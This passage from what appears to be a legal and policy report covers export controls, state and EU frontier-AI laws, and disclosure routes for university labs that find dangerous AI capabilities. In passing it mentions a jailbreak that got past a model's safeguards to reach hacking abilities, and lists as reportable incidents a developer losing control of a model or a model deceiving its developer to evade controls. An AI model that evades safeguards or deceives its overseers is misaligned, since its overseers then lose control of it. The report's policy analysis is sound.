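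| Person in the room | Deemed export? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | No |
| Iranian citizen with US permanent residence | No | No |
| French citizen on a visiting scholar's visa | Yes, to France | Probably not, because France is in the Australia Group |
| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | Yes, to Canada | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Chinese citizen on a student visa | Yes, to China | Yes |

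If the lab had intended to publish the whole protocol, it would not have needed a licence for anyone in the room, even though the technology and the people would be the same.

The simplest precaution is to leave the method off the slides. A lab that has followed the containment steps will already have limited the details to the few people who need them for their work, so it will have fewer releases to check. Those people may include a foreign student, especially if the student made the discovery. The lab can't release to the student what the student already knows, but it could release a colleague's later improvements, so it should tell the export-control office about the student's involvement on the first day.

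Excluding every foreign member of the group would be a poor substitute for checking. It could breach anti-discrimination law, and the table shows that it would often be unnecessary.

### Recipients and end uses

Even an EAR99 item can need a licence if it goes to a restricted recipient. BIS's Entity List names organisations, including some universities, that face extra restrictions. According to Miller & Chevalier, the chip-software company Cadence Design Systems exported its products to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the list. BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" who its customer was. The company's penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

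A lab that shares a withheld model with vetted users should therefore check each user's organisation as well as the individual. In 2025, BIS adopted and then suspended a rule that would extend the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. If the suspension then lapses, labs will also have to find out who owns a recipient organisation.

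The last question is what the recipient will do with the item. BIS can require a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled item if the sender knows it is for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in certain countries. Akin Gump reports that in 2025 BIS applied these rules to AI training. An American may need a licence to provide "support" for training a model on behalf of an organisation based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, if they know the model will be used for one of those purposes.

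The rule on support covers what people do as well as what they send. A professor who helps a foreign weapons programme fine-tune a model can't rely on the original weights having been public. Most labs are more likely to get an email from an unfamiliar institute asking for a withheld model. If the sender won't explain why they want it, the lab should refuse.

### Does withholding a result lose the exclusion?

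The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) usually apply to the part of its research that a lab withholds. Under a note by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to section 734.8, technology or software becomes subject to the EAR once researchers decide to keep it "restricted or proprietary", and BIS makes no exception for good motives. A lab that withholds a protocol because of its own judgement about safety could argue that it hasn't accepted a restriction from anyone, and so still meets the section's definition, which describes research whose authors "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". But the note specifically covers researchers who choose to restrict their own results.

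Losing the exclusion matters only if the technology is otherwise controlled, or if the recipient or end use creates a problem. A lab that loses it returns to the third question on the list, and the answer is often that no control applies.

| What the lab withholds | On a control list? | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general protein model | Probably not | The lab checks recipients and end uses, but few people need a licence |
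| Prompts that make a chatbot better at hacking | Possibly | Depends on whether they count as technology for developing intrusion software |
| Code for an agent that breaks into computers | Possibly | Some foreign recipients may need a licence or a licence exception |
| A protocol for making a listed virus more transmissible | Yes | The lab needs a licence for many foreign students and collaborators |
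| Designs for new nerve agents | Probably, under ITAR | Stricter rules on weapons may apply |

A lab that withholds part of a paper keeps the exclusion for the rest. Section 734.8 protects results to the extent that researchers are free to publish them, so a group can publish its benchmark scores and discuss them with anyone while withholding the protocol. The withheld part can regain the exclusion once all restrictions on publishing it have ended.

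It is less clear whether export controls apply when a lab delays publication. A lab that plans to publish everything can reasonably say it intends to publish, even if it first spends two months confirming a finding. If it promises a software vendor not to publish for 90 days, it has accepted a restriction, and the technology could be subject to the EAR until the 90 days end. The lab should record its intention in a dated note and avoid describing a result as permanently withheld before it has decided.

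Outside review can also affect the exclusion. The regulation allows a sponsor to check a paper for the sponsor's proprietary information and allows a temporary delay to protect patents, but it doesn't list safety review. Researchers are still free to publish if a university committee only advises the lab, but they may not be if the committee can forbid publication. This is a reason to keep a voluntary review advisory until the export-control office has looked at its terms, although a binding review would offer better protection.

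BIS still considers research "intended to be published" after voluntary review by the US government, as long as the lab releases it in line with that review and any resulting controls. Mandatory federal restrictions can put the exclusion in doubt. Under the 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research, the risk plan for a federally funded project can limit how a lab shares its information. The lab can't assume that the exclusion covers the restricted results until it has satisfied those limits and is free to publish. Stony Brook University describes a similar rule under ITAR, where university research stops being fundamental if the researchers accept restrictions on publishing it.

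This gives labs a strange incentive to publish hazardous results rather than share them privately. If a controlled protocol came out of a US lab's own fundamental research and no other law or agreement prevents it, the lab can post the protocol online without an export licence, but it may need a licence to show the protocol privately to one trusted vaccine researcher from Brazil. Congress and BIS designed the system to stop particular foreigners from getting technology that Americans were keeping to themselves, so it works poorly for information that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. BIS could fix part of this by letting labs share results they have restricted for safety reasons within an approved project without losing the fundamental research exclusion.

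### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

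The order came after a US company told officials that researchers could use a jailbreak to get past Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. Anthropic disagreed about the danger, saying the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The order therefore rested on a disputed claim about uplift, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

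Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), ending the order after 18 days.

Mayer Brown's lawyers say Commerce's action broke with earlier practice in two ways. Commerce seemed to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology, where the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. It also treated using the model over the internet as receiving an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked it.

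Commerce based its order on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a BIS rule that lets it tell a particular person that they need a licence because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The rule names specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

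Commerce addressed the order to Anthropic, so it never bound a university. But Commerce could apply the same reasoning to one, because neither source of authority applies only to companies, and the rule on military intelligence covers any item subject to the EAR.

A lab that cautiously restricted access to its model would be the most likely target. An open-weight model on a public website is published, so the military-intelligence rule doesn't apply to it. That exclusion doesn't cover a model that a lab keeps on its own server and offers only to vetted users. If Commerce sent that lab a similar letter, the lab might have to cut off its foreign users immediately, including members of the group that built the model. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks for an exemption, which covered only one of the two models. A university would probably have less influence in Washington than Anthropic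 and a larger share of foreign staff on the project.

This seems unlikely. Commerce withdrew the order quickly, and the order applied to two of the most capable hacking models then available. When BIS wrote a general rule on remote access in November, it took the more conventional approach of requiring licences for the chips in certain foreign data centres. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that this rule narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely reverse it. The June order poses little risk to a university that hosts an ordinary protein model. A university that hosts a highly capable hacking agent should at least know which of its users are foreign nationals and be able to suspend their access within a day.

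### How Europe's exemption differs

The EU's rules are in Regulation 2021/821, which applies in every member state, though national authorities issue the licences. Annex I lists the controlled items, many of which are also on the US list. It has no general entry for model weights. Sending software or technology outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available online to someone outside.

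The EU has no general equivalent of a deemed export. A lab in Rotterdam can usually explain a result to a Chinese student in the room without an export licence, but might need one to email the same explanation to Beijing. A narrower rule on technical assistance covers help to residents of non-EU countries who are temporarily in the EU, if the help relates to listed items and a weapons use.

Annex I of the EU regulation exempts technology that is already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work undertaken mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The US directive of 1985 counts both basic and applied research as fundamental, so American researchers can have a practical aim and still qualify for the exclusion if their work is open.

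Because of this difference, a European lab doesn't lose the exemption for basic research merely by keeping a finding private, but it can't gain the exemption by promising to publish. A model built to help companies design better vaccines by predicting immune escape has a practical aim, so it may not qualify even if every part of it will be public. The exemption also covers only technology. Software has to qualify in another way, such as by already being in the public domain, and the regulation doesn't make clear whether a model's weights are software or technology.

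In September 2021, the European Commission issued non-binding guidance for research organisations, Recommendation 2021/1700. It advises them to set up internal compliance programmes, with a senior manager responsible, training for staff, and checks on projects, partners and visitors. To help researchers tell basic research from applied research, it points to the nine-level scale that engineers use to describe how close a technology is to practical use. Work at the lowest levels is the most likely to qualify as basic research. The scale fits AI models badly, because a protein model trained to answer a basic research question can be used right away as a design tool by anyone with the weights.

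### The Fouchier case

The most important European dispute over the exemption arose from research on H5N1 avian influenza. In 2011 Ron Fouchier and his colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to publish the method in *Science*, but the Dutch government told them they needed an export licence to send the manuscript to the United States. Fouchier applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and the paper appeared in June.

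Erasmus went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence, arguing that the work was basic research and that the methods were already public. In September 2013 a Dutch district court rejected both arguments. The judges found that the research had a practical aim and that Fouchier's team had combined and extended known methods in ways that were not yet public. They read the exemptions for basic research and public information narrowly because the law's purpose is to stop the spread of weapons.

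Virologists objected that a licence requirement could give governments control over scientific publishing. The European Society for Virology took the complaint to the President of the European Commission. The court's supporters could reply that the government granted the licence within days of the application, and that it made sense to check a paper of this sort.

An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had received its licence and so had no remaining decision to challenge. The 2013 ruling therefore isn't a binding precedent, but no higher court has rejected its reasoning.

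Under current American rules, a US university that intended to publish all of the same manuscript could send it to a foreign journal without an export licence, because it would count as published information. A Dutch university can't assume this. If a European lab's model produces a detailed method for modifying a listed virus, the lab should ask its national licensing authority before submitting the paper to a journal outside the EU. It should also ask before posting a preprint, which would make the method available everywhere at once.

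Unlike US export law, the European approach gives governments a chance to stop a dangerous paper. It also makes a lab's obligations depend on whether its research had a "practical aim", which reasonable officials could disagree about. The approach has one clear advantage for a cautious lab, which can keep a basic finding private without making its legal position worse.

### The UK and China

The UK kept an older version of the EU regulation after Brexit, alongside its own Export Control Order 2008. Its exemptions for public information and basic scientific research are much the same as the EU's. Sharing technology with a foreign colleague inside the UK doesn't normally require a licence, but it can if the person sharing it knows that someone will use it abroad for weapons of mass destruction. The government also vets many foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme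 before they arrive. Clearance allows a person to join a project in a sensitive field, but it doesn't replace a licence for sending the results overseas.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and related data as well as goods. It treats the transfer of a controlled item from a Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreign one as an export, which can include a transfer inside China. In this it is closer to the American rules than to the European ones. The law itself has no general exclusion for university research intended for publication. A separate catalogue lists technologies whose export China bans or restricts, including some AI techniques such as personalised recommendation. A group with members in Shanghai and Boston therefore has to check both countries' rules before it shares a withheld model, and permission from one government doesn't count as permission from the other.

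## Do the laws written for frontier developers reach universities?

The laws written for frontier developers rarely reach universities. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but all three apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, far more than the largest academic models have used. The EU's AI Act has lower thresholds and can apply to a university that releases a general-purpose language model, but probably not to one that releases a biological design model. The companies these laws do cover have to report incidents, but discovering that a model could help someone make a weapon doesn't count as one.

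### The three state laws

The state laws share most of their text. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only designs proteins would probably not be general enough to qualify, however large it was.

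Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

The revenue test may not exempt large research universities. It counts gross revenue from any source, and a research university with a hospital can take in several billion dollars a year. If that university trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, it would probably have the same duties as OpenAI. Universities fall outside these laws because they lack the computing power to train such a model.

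The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's researchers shared computing power. California's law has no exemption for universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists New York's exemption among the main differences between the two laws.

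The New York exemption is fairly narrow. It wouldn't cover a university that ran its model as a commercial service. Read literally, it also leaves out a university in Massachusetts whose model operates in New York. State universities may not need the exemption, because the law applies to a "person", which it defines as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, has the same definition of a person but no academic exemption. It could therefore apply to the private University of Chicago but not to the public University of Illinois. The act makes one concession to research by not counting a frontier model as "deployed" when its developer shares it mainly so that others can research it. The developer then doesn't have to publish a release report.

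Illinois law is also somewhat unclear about labs that fine-tune someone else's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois definition is looser. A model's total includes its original training run, so a strict reader could conclude that even briefly fine-tuning a very large open-weight model makes a lab a frontier developer. Legislators probably didn't intend this, but an Illinois lab with such a project should ask the university's lawyers.

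An earlier version of the New York bill would have covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Earlier versions already exempted academic research. Even so, a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent about $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill, as Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

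### What a covered developer has to report

All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

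A company that discovers during testing that its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon therefore has no incident to report. A large developer would have to summarise the finding when it releases the model, and must send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. A university that copied the companies' incident rules would have no rule for discovering a hazardous capability during testing, which is when labs most need one.

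The state laws are more helpful on which baseline to use when measuring uplift. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline is therefore sources such as libraries and websites, and a developer can't dismiss a risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

### When does the EU research exemption end?

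The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research, both in *Article 2*. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July but left both exclusions unchanged.

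The research exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when the lab first makes the model available in the EU, even free of charge, or first puts a system built on it to its intended use there. The exclusion never covers testing in real-world conditions. A lab that keeps a model on its own machines and only runs experiments on it is still covered. Publishing the weights will normally end the exclusion, because the European Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. This also applies to universities outside the EU if people in the EU can download the model.

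The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", so a university lab that gives away its weights with no business purpose could counter that it has never made a model available. That argument would be weaker if the university had a spin-off company selling the same model.

It is harder to say when Article 2(6) stops applying, because that depends on the lab's purpose and the Act doesn't define scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(6) as covering only models that a lab built specifically for science and uses for nothing else, which would exclude a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in a laboratory. Pistillo also cites Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023, before the Act was final, that releasing a model publicly ends the exemption because the release is unlikely to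 have science as its only purpose.

Pistillo looks for a definition of scientific research in the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates it from product development. The regulation defines scientific research as work that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions that limit people's exposure. Applied to AI, this definition suggests that a model on a locked-down machine is still research, while one that anybody can download is not. Other lawyers prefer the definition in EU data-protection law, which includes applied and privately funded work and would be more favourable to universities.

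Until a court decides, a lab should assume that both exclusions end when it publishes the weights. Sharing the model only with vetted scientists for research would give it a better claim to keep the Article 2(6) exclusion.

Losing the exclusion doesn't always bring new duties. The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose ones, which the European Commission takes to mean models that were trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A genome model generates DNA sequences, so it seems to fall outside this definition. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes a similar example from the Commission's guidelines, a model that repairs damaged images and is probably out of scope even though it was trained with 10²⁴ operations.

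A university that releases a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power applies only to general-purpose models, and it is the only provision in the four laws that could impose the full set of duties on a developer because of a smaller model's abilities.

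A lab that fine-tunes another developer's general-purpose model usually doesn't take on that developer's duties. Under the guidelines, it becomes a provider itself only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

| Law | Threshold | Exemption for universities or research | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | None | 15 days |
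| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Academic AI research at accredited universities in the state; Empire AI | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | None, though public universities may fall outside | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²³ operations, with language, image or video output; more duties above 10²⁵ or by designation | Two research exclusions, which normally end on public release | "Without undue delay", for systemic-risk models only |

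The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### How far below the thresholds are academic models?

A lab can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (pieces of text or, in a genome model, DNA bases) that the model trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

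Evo 2, an openly released genome model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its university partners, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA bases. Apertus, a public language model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Estimated operations | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
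|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 times below | 45 times below |
| Apertus | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 times below | 16 times below |

The rule leaves out some computation, especially for models that process very long sequences, but it would have to underestimate the total by a factor of 16 for the American laws to cover Apertus.

Both models are well above the EU's 10²³ threshold. Apertus generates language, so it counts as general-purpose, and its developers said they had taken the Act's transparency duties into account. Evo 2 used more than 20 times the threshold but probably doesn't count as general-purpose, because it generates DNA sequences.

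The margin below 10²⁵ is much smaller. A model the size of Apertus would cross that threshold with about 24 trillion training tokens, compared with about 240 trillion for 10²⁶. The next large public model in Europe could therefore well have systemic-risk duties.

Most academic models are trained with far less computation than any of these thresholds. A graphics processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. The smallest biological models in Epoch AI's survey took roughly that much to train, and the American threshold is almost three million times higher.

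### Should these laws cover universities?

One argument for exempting universities is the cost of complying. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, an expense that a company can absorb but that would be too high for a professor with five students. Another argument is that the rules would mostly burden harmless work. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the same reasoning applies to a university lab.

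Academic freedom also matters, and the AI Act's recitals cite respect for the freedom of science as a reason for the Act's research exclusion. If researchers had to report to a regulator before publishing, officials could discourage research they dislike, including studies that expose weaknesses in government systems or in a favoured company's models.

The case against is that small or specialised models can be hazardous too, as the Toronto worm showed. California's legislators partly conceded this in the same list of findings, writing that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law.

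Repealing New York's exemption wouldn't address this, since no academic model is close to the threshold. Lowering the threshold would also be a poor remedy, because a threshold low enough to cover a model that trains in a day on one processor would cover nearly every model anyone trains.

A rule could name the dangerous capability instead. In July 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The ban has no compute threshold. It can apply to an open-source system even if the developer never intended it to produce such images, as long as they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A university that releases an image generator therefore has to consider this capability, however small the system is.

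Biology would be harder to regulate this way because there are no agreed tests for most of the capabilities on Pannu and colleagues' list, whereas anyone can recognise a prohibited image. Until those tests exist, a narrow duty to tell a named authority about a suspected capability seems more realistic than requiring every lab to prove its model safe. This duty would also cost much less than a framework and an annual audit.

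### Would Congress change the position?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it, so they impose no requirements on universities yet. Whether a bill would apply to universities if passed depends mainly on how it defines a covered developer. A bill that combines a high compute threshold with a revenue test would exclude nearly all academic labs, while one based on model capability could cover some.

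Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal aimed mainly at the federal government, would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, but would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university with a large hospital would meet California's revenue test but not Anthropic's, so it could train a model well above 10²⁵ operations without being covered. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

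California may revise its definitions sooner. Its Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, considering comments from academics and others. But the department is instructed to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so it is unlikely to recommend adding small biological models.

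## Who outside the university should be told?

A lab should first tell whoever can reduce the danger. If a company hosts the model, it is usually the one to tell. If the weights are already public, the lab has to look for others who can defend against the capability, such as companies that screen DNA orders. University labs rarely have a legal duty to tell anyone, except for the reports that some life-science funders require. They also have few places to send a report. In early December 2026, neither the US nor the UK government appeared to run a public channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities.

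### Who can act on a report?

| Recipient | What it can do | Channel for outside reports |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Change safeguards, restrict access or delay a release | Usually for security flaws or jailbreaks |
| CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre | Test the model and alert other agencies | None apparent for capabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test the model and advise government | None apparent for capabilities |
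| CERT/CC | Coordinate fixes among software companies | Yes, for software vulnerabilities |
| The funder | Change the project's terms or pay for containment | The lab's grant officer |
| Biosecurity bodies | Judge a biological finding and warn DNA suppliers | Mostly personal contact |

Developers know their models best, but they designed most of their reporting forms for other problems. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, pointed to OpenAI's page for security vulnerabilities and Anthropic's tool for reporting harmful content, and recommended that developers add an explicit option for reporting capabilities. In 2025 both companies offered bounties for jailbreaks that defeated their biological safeguards. A dangerous capability found without a jailbreak may not fit any category on a company's form. The lab can use the security channel anyway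 and state in the first line that the report concerns a capability.

The US centre would be a natural second recipient. It began as NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. However, its role is to be industry's main point of contact, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists only a media contact. NIST's older page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, invited experts to collaborate with the centre rather than to send it findings. NIST isn't a regulator, so the centre couldn't order a developer to act.

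The UK AI Security Institute has similar expertise and tests models before and after release. A British lab, or a lab with a contact at the institute, may get a well-informed answer. A US lab should check the export rules before sending it withheld technical details.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has the clearest public channel. Anyone can report a software vulnerability through its VINCE platform, with or without an account. CERT/CC has also occasionally handled flaws in AI safeguards. In April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. But a model's ability to design a toxin is very different from the problems CERT/CC usually handles, so a lab should ask whether it will take such a case before describing the capability.

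If the capability is biological, the lab may do better to tell a specialist group. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, works on screening DNA orders, and nonprofits such as SecureBio test models for biological risks. These groups can judge whether a finding is new and often know whom to call, but they can't compel anyone to act. If the lab suspects that someone has stolen its results or plans to use them in an attack, it should go to the police. In the US, each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

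A funder can allow a lab to spend grant money on containment or to drop a promise to release the model's weights. The lab may need that permission before it can safely change its plans.

### What did the June 2026 order add?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a voluntary framework for developers of advanced models, but it did not create a place for outside researchers to report a dangerous model.

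The Gold Eagle clearinghouse launched in mid-July. It collects and checks reports of software flaws, many found by AI, and removes duplicates. It then routes selected reports to VINCE for disclosure, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still tells people to use VINCE for traditional vulnerability reports, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

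Suppose a university's agent finds 40 unknown flaws in widely used software. The lab can report them to the software's maintainers, and to VINCE if they need help coordinating a fix. But patching all 40 wouldn't stop the agent from finding more, and Gold Eagle has no stated role in deciding who should have the agent.

Even for software flaws, the lab shouldn't expect a quick response from the government. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris warns that CERT/CC has too few analysts for a clearinghouse of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. She also worries that storing so many unpatched flaws in one place gives attackers an obvious target. She still sees value in a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach overworked maintainers, if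 the government runs it well.

The order's framework for developers is closer to what a lab with a dangerous model would need. The government was to design a process for developers to ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and to give agencies up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive it. The National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order doesn't exclude universities, so one that trained a powerful hacking model could try to take part. A cyber test wouldn't help a lab with a dangerous protein model, and the framework is for developers, which leaves out labs that only tested someone else's model.

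### How software disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix or guard against a problem before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. In software, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the product. The company reproduces the flaw, works out which versions it affects and writes a patch. The two sides agree on a date to release the patch and an explanation together.

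If the company doesn't answer, or many companies use the same faulty code, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. The coordinator finds the right contacts, shares the report and keeps everyone to a common publication date. CERT/CC usually publishes 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. Deadlines give companies a reason to fix problems they might otherwise ignore.

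Not all researchers agree on when to publish. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) avoids the older term "responsible disclosure" because people disagree about what counts as responsible. But companies and governments broadly accept coordinated disclosure. In July 2026, US, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies issued CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which advises software makers to publish a disclosure policy and set up a process for sorting reports and fixing the flaws. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), the guidance also suggests outside coordinators for companies that can't do all this themselves.

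### Where the comparison fails

A dangerous capability may have no patch. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests or add a filter, but the model often keeps the underlying ability. Removing that ability may also remove useful ones, since a model that can't predict immune escape is less helpful for designing vaccines. When no patch exists, as with the Toronto worm, a lab has no obvious date on which publishing becomes safe.

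Many models may share the capability. If a lab tells only one developer, users can switch to another company's model, but telling ten raises the chance of a leak and may teach some of them how to build something they didn't have. The lab could first test a few comparable models to see whether the problem is specific to one product. It would then have to tell each affected developer separately. The largest AI companies agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but a university isn't a member and can't count on the Forum to pass a report along.

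Deciding whom to tell is hardest when the model's weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A company can restrict access to a hosted model even after the capability becomes known, but once the weights are public, secrecy is the only protection left. The lab then has a strong reason to tell very few people, and to choose people who can build a defence.

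The comparison with software still helps when the defence itself has a flaw. CISA notes that defenders can't patch everything and sometimes need other countermeasures, such as tools that detect an attack. In biology, for example, Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that the software used to screen DNA orders often missed them. They privately told screening companies and US officials, and the makers of the software developed patches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the work only after that, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The patched software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

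This succeeded without anyone having to recall a protein model. The researchers identified a small group of defenders who could all improve the same kind of product. A lab whose model makes a virus better at evading immunity has no comparable group to warn. Vaccine developers might use the warning, but they would need months or years to do so.

### Two proposals for a reporting system

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that Congress set up an office to receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers, outside testers and independent researchers. They based the proposal on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and other organisations. The office's staff would judge how serious each report was and send it to a group of agencies with the right expertise. Biological reports might go to the health and defence departments, for instance, and cyber reports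 to CISA.

One of their hypothetical cases resembles one a university might face. Academic biosecurity researchers test a protein-design tool before its release and find that it can produce workable pathogen designs. They tell the developer, who should report the finding to the office. If the developer doesn't, the researchers do. Government laboratories then check the result, and the agencies ask the developer to restrict access and work with DNA suppliers on better screening.

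The office would employ 15 people and cost about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one leads to a useful defence. O'Brien and colleagues expected most early reports to come from five to ten leading companies. They thought independent researchers might send more reports of lower quality, though some would be important. They suggested a common reporting form and agreed levels of urgency to help sort the reports.

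A central office would be risky because it would hold an unusually valuable collection of secrets, and its staff would need to judge claims that experts often dispute. O'Brien and colleagues propose collecting only the information needed to send a report to the right agency. They also prefer that the central office receive reports but not handle the response, because biological and cyber threats need different expertise.

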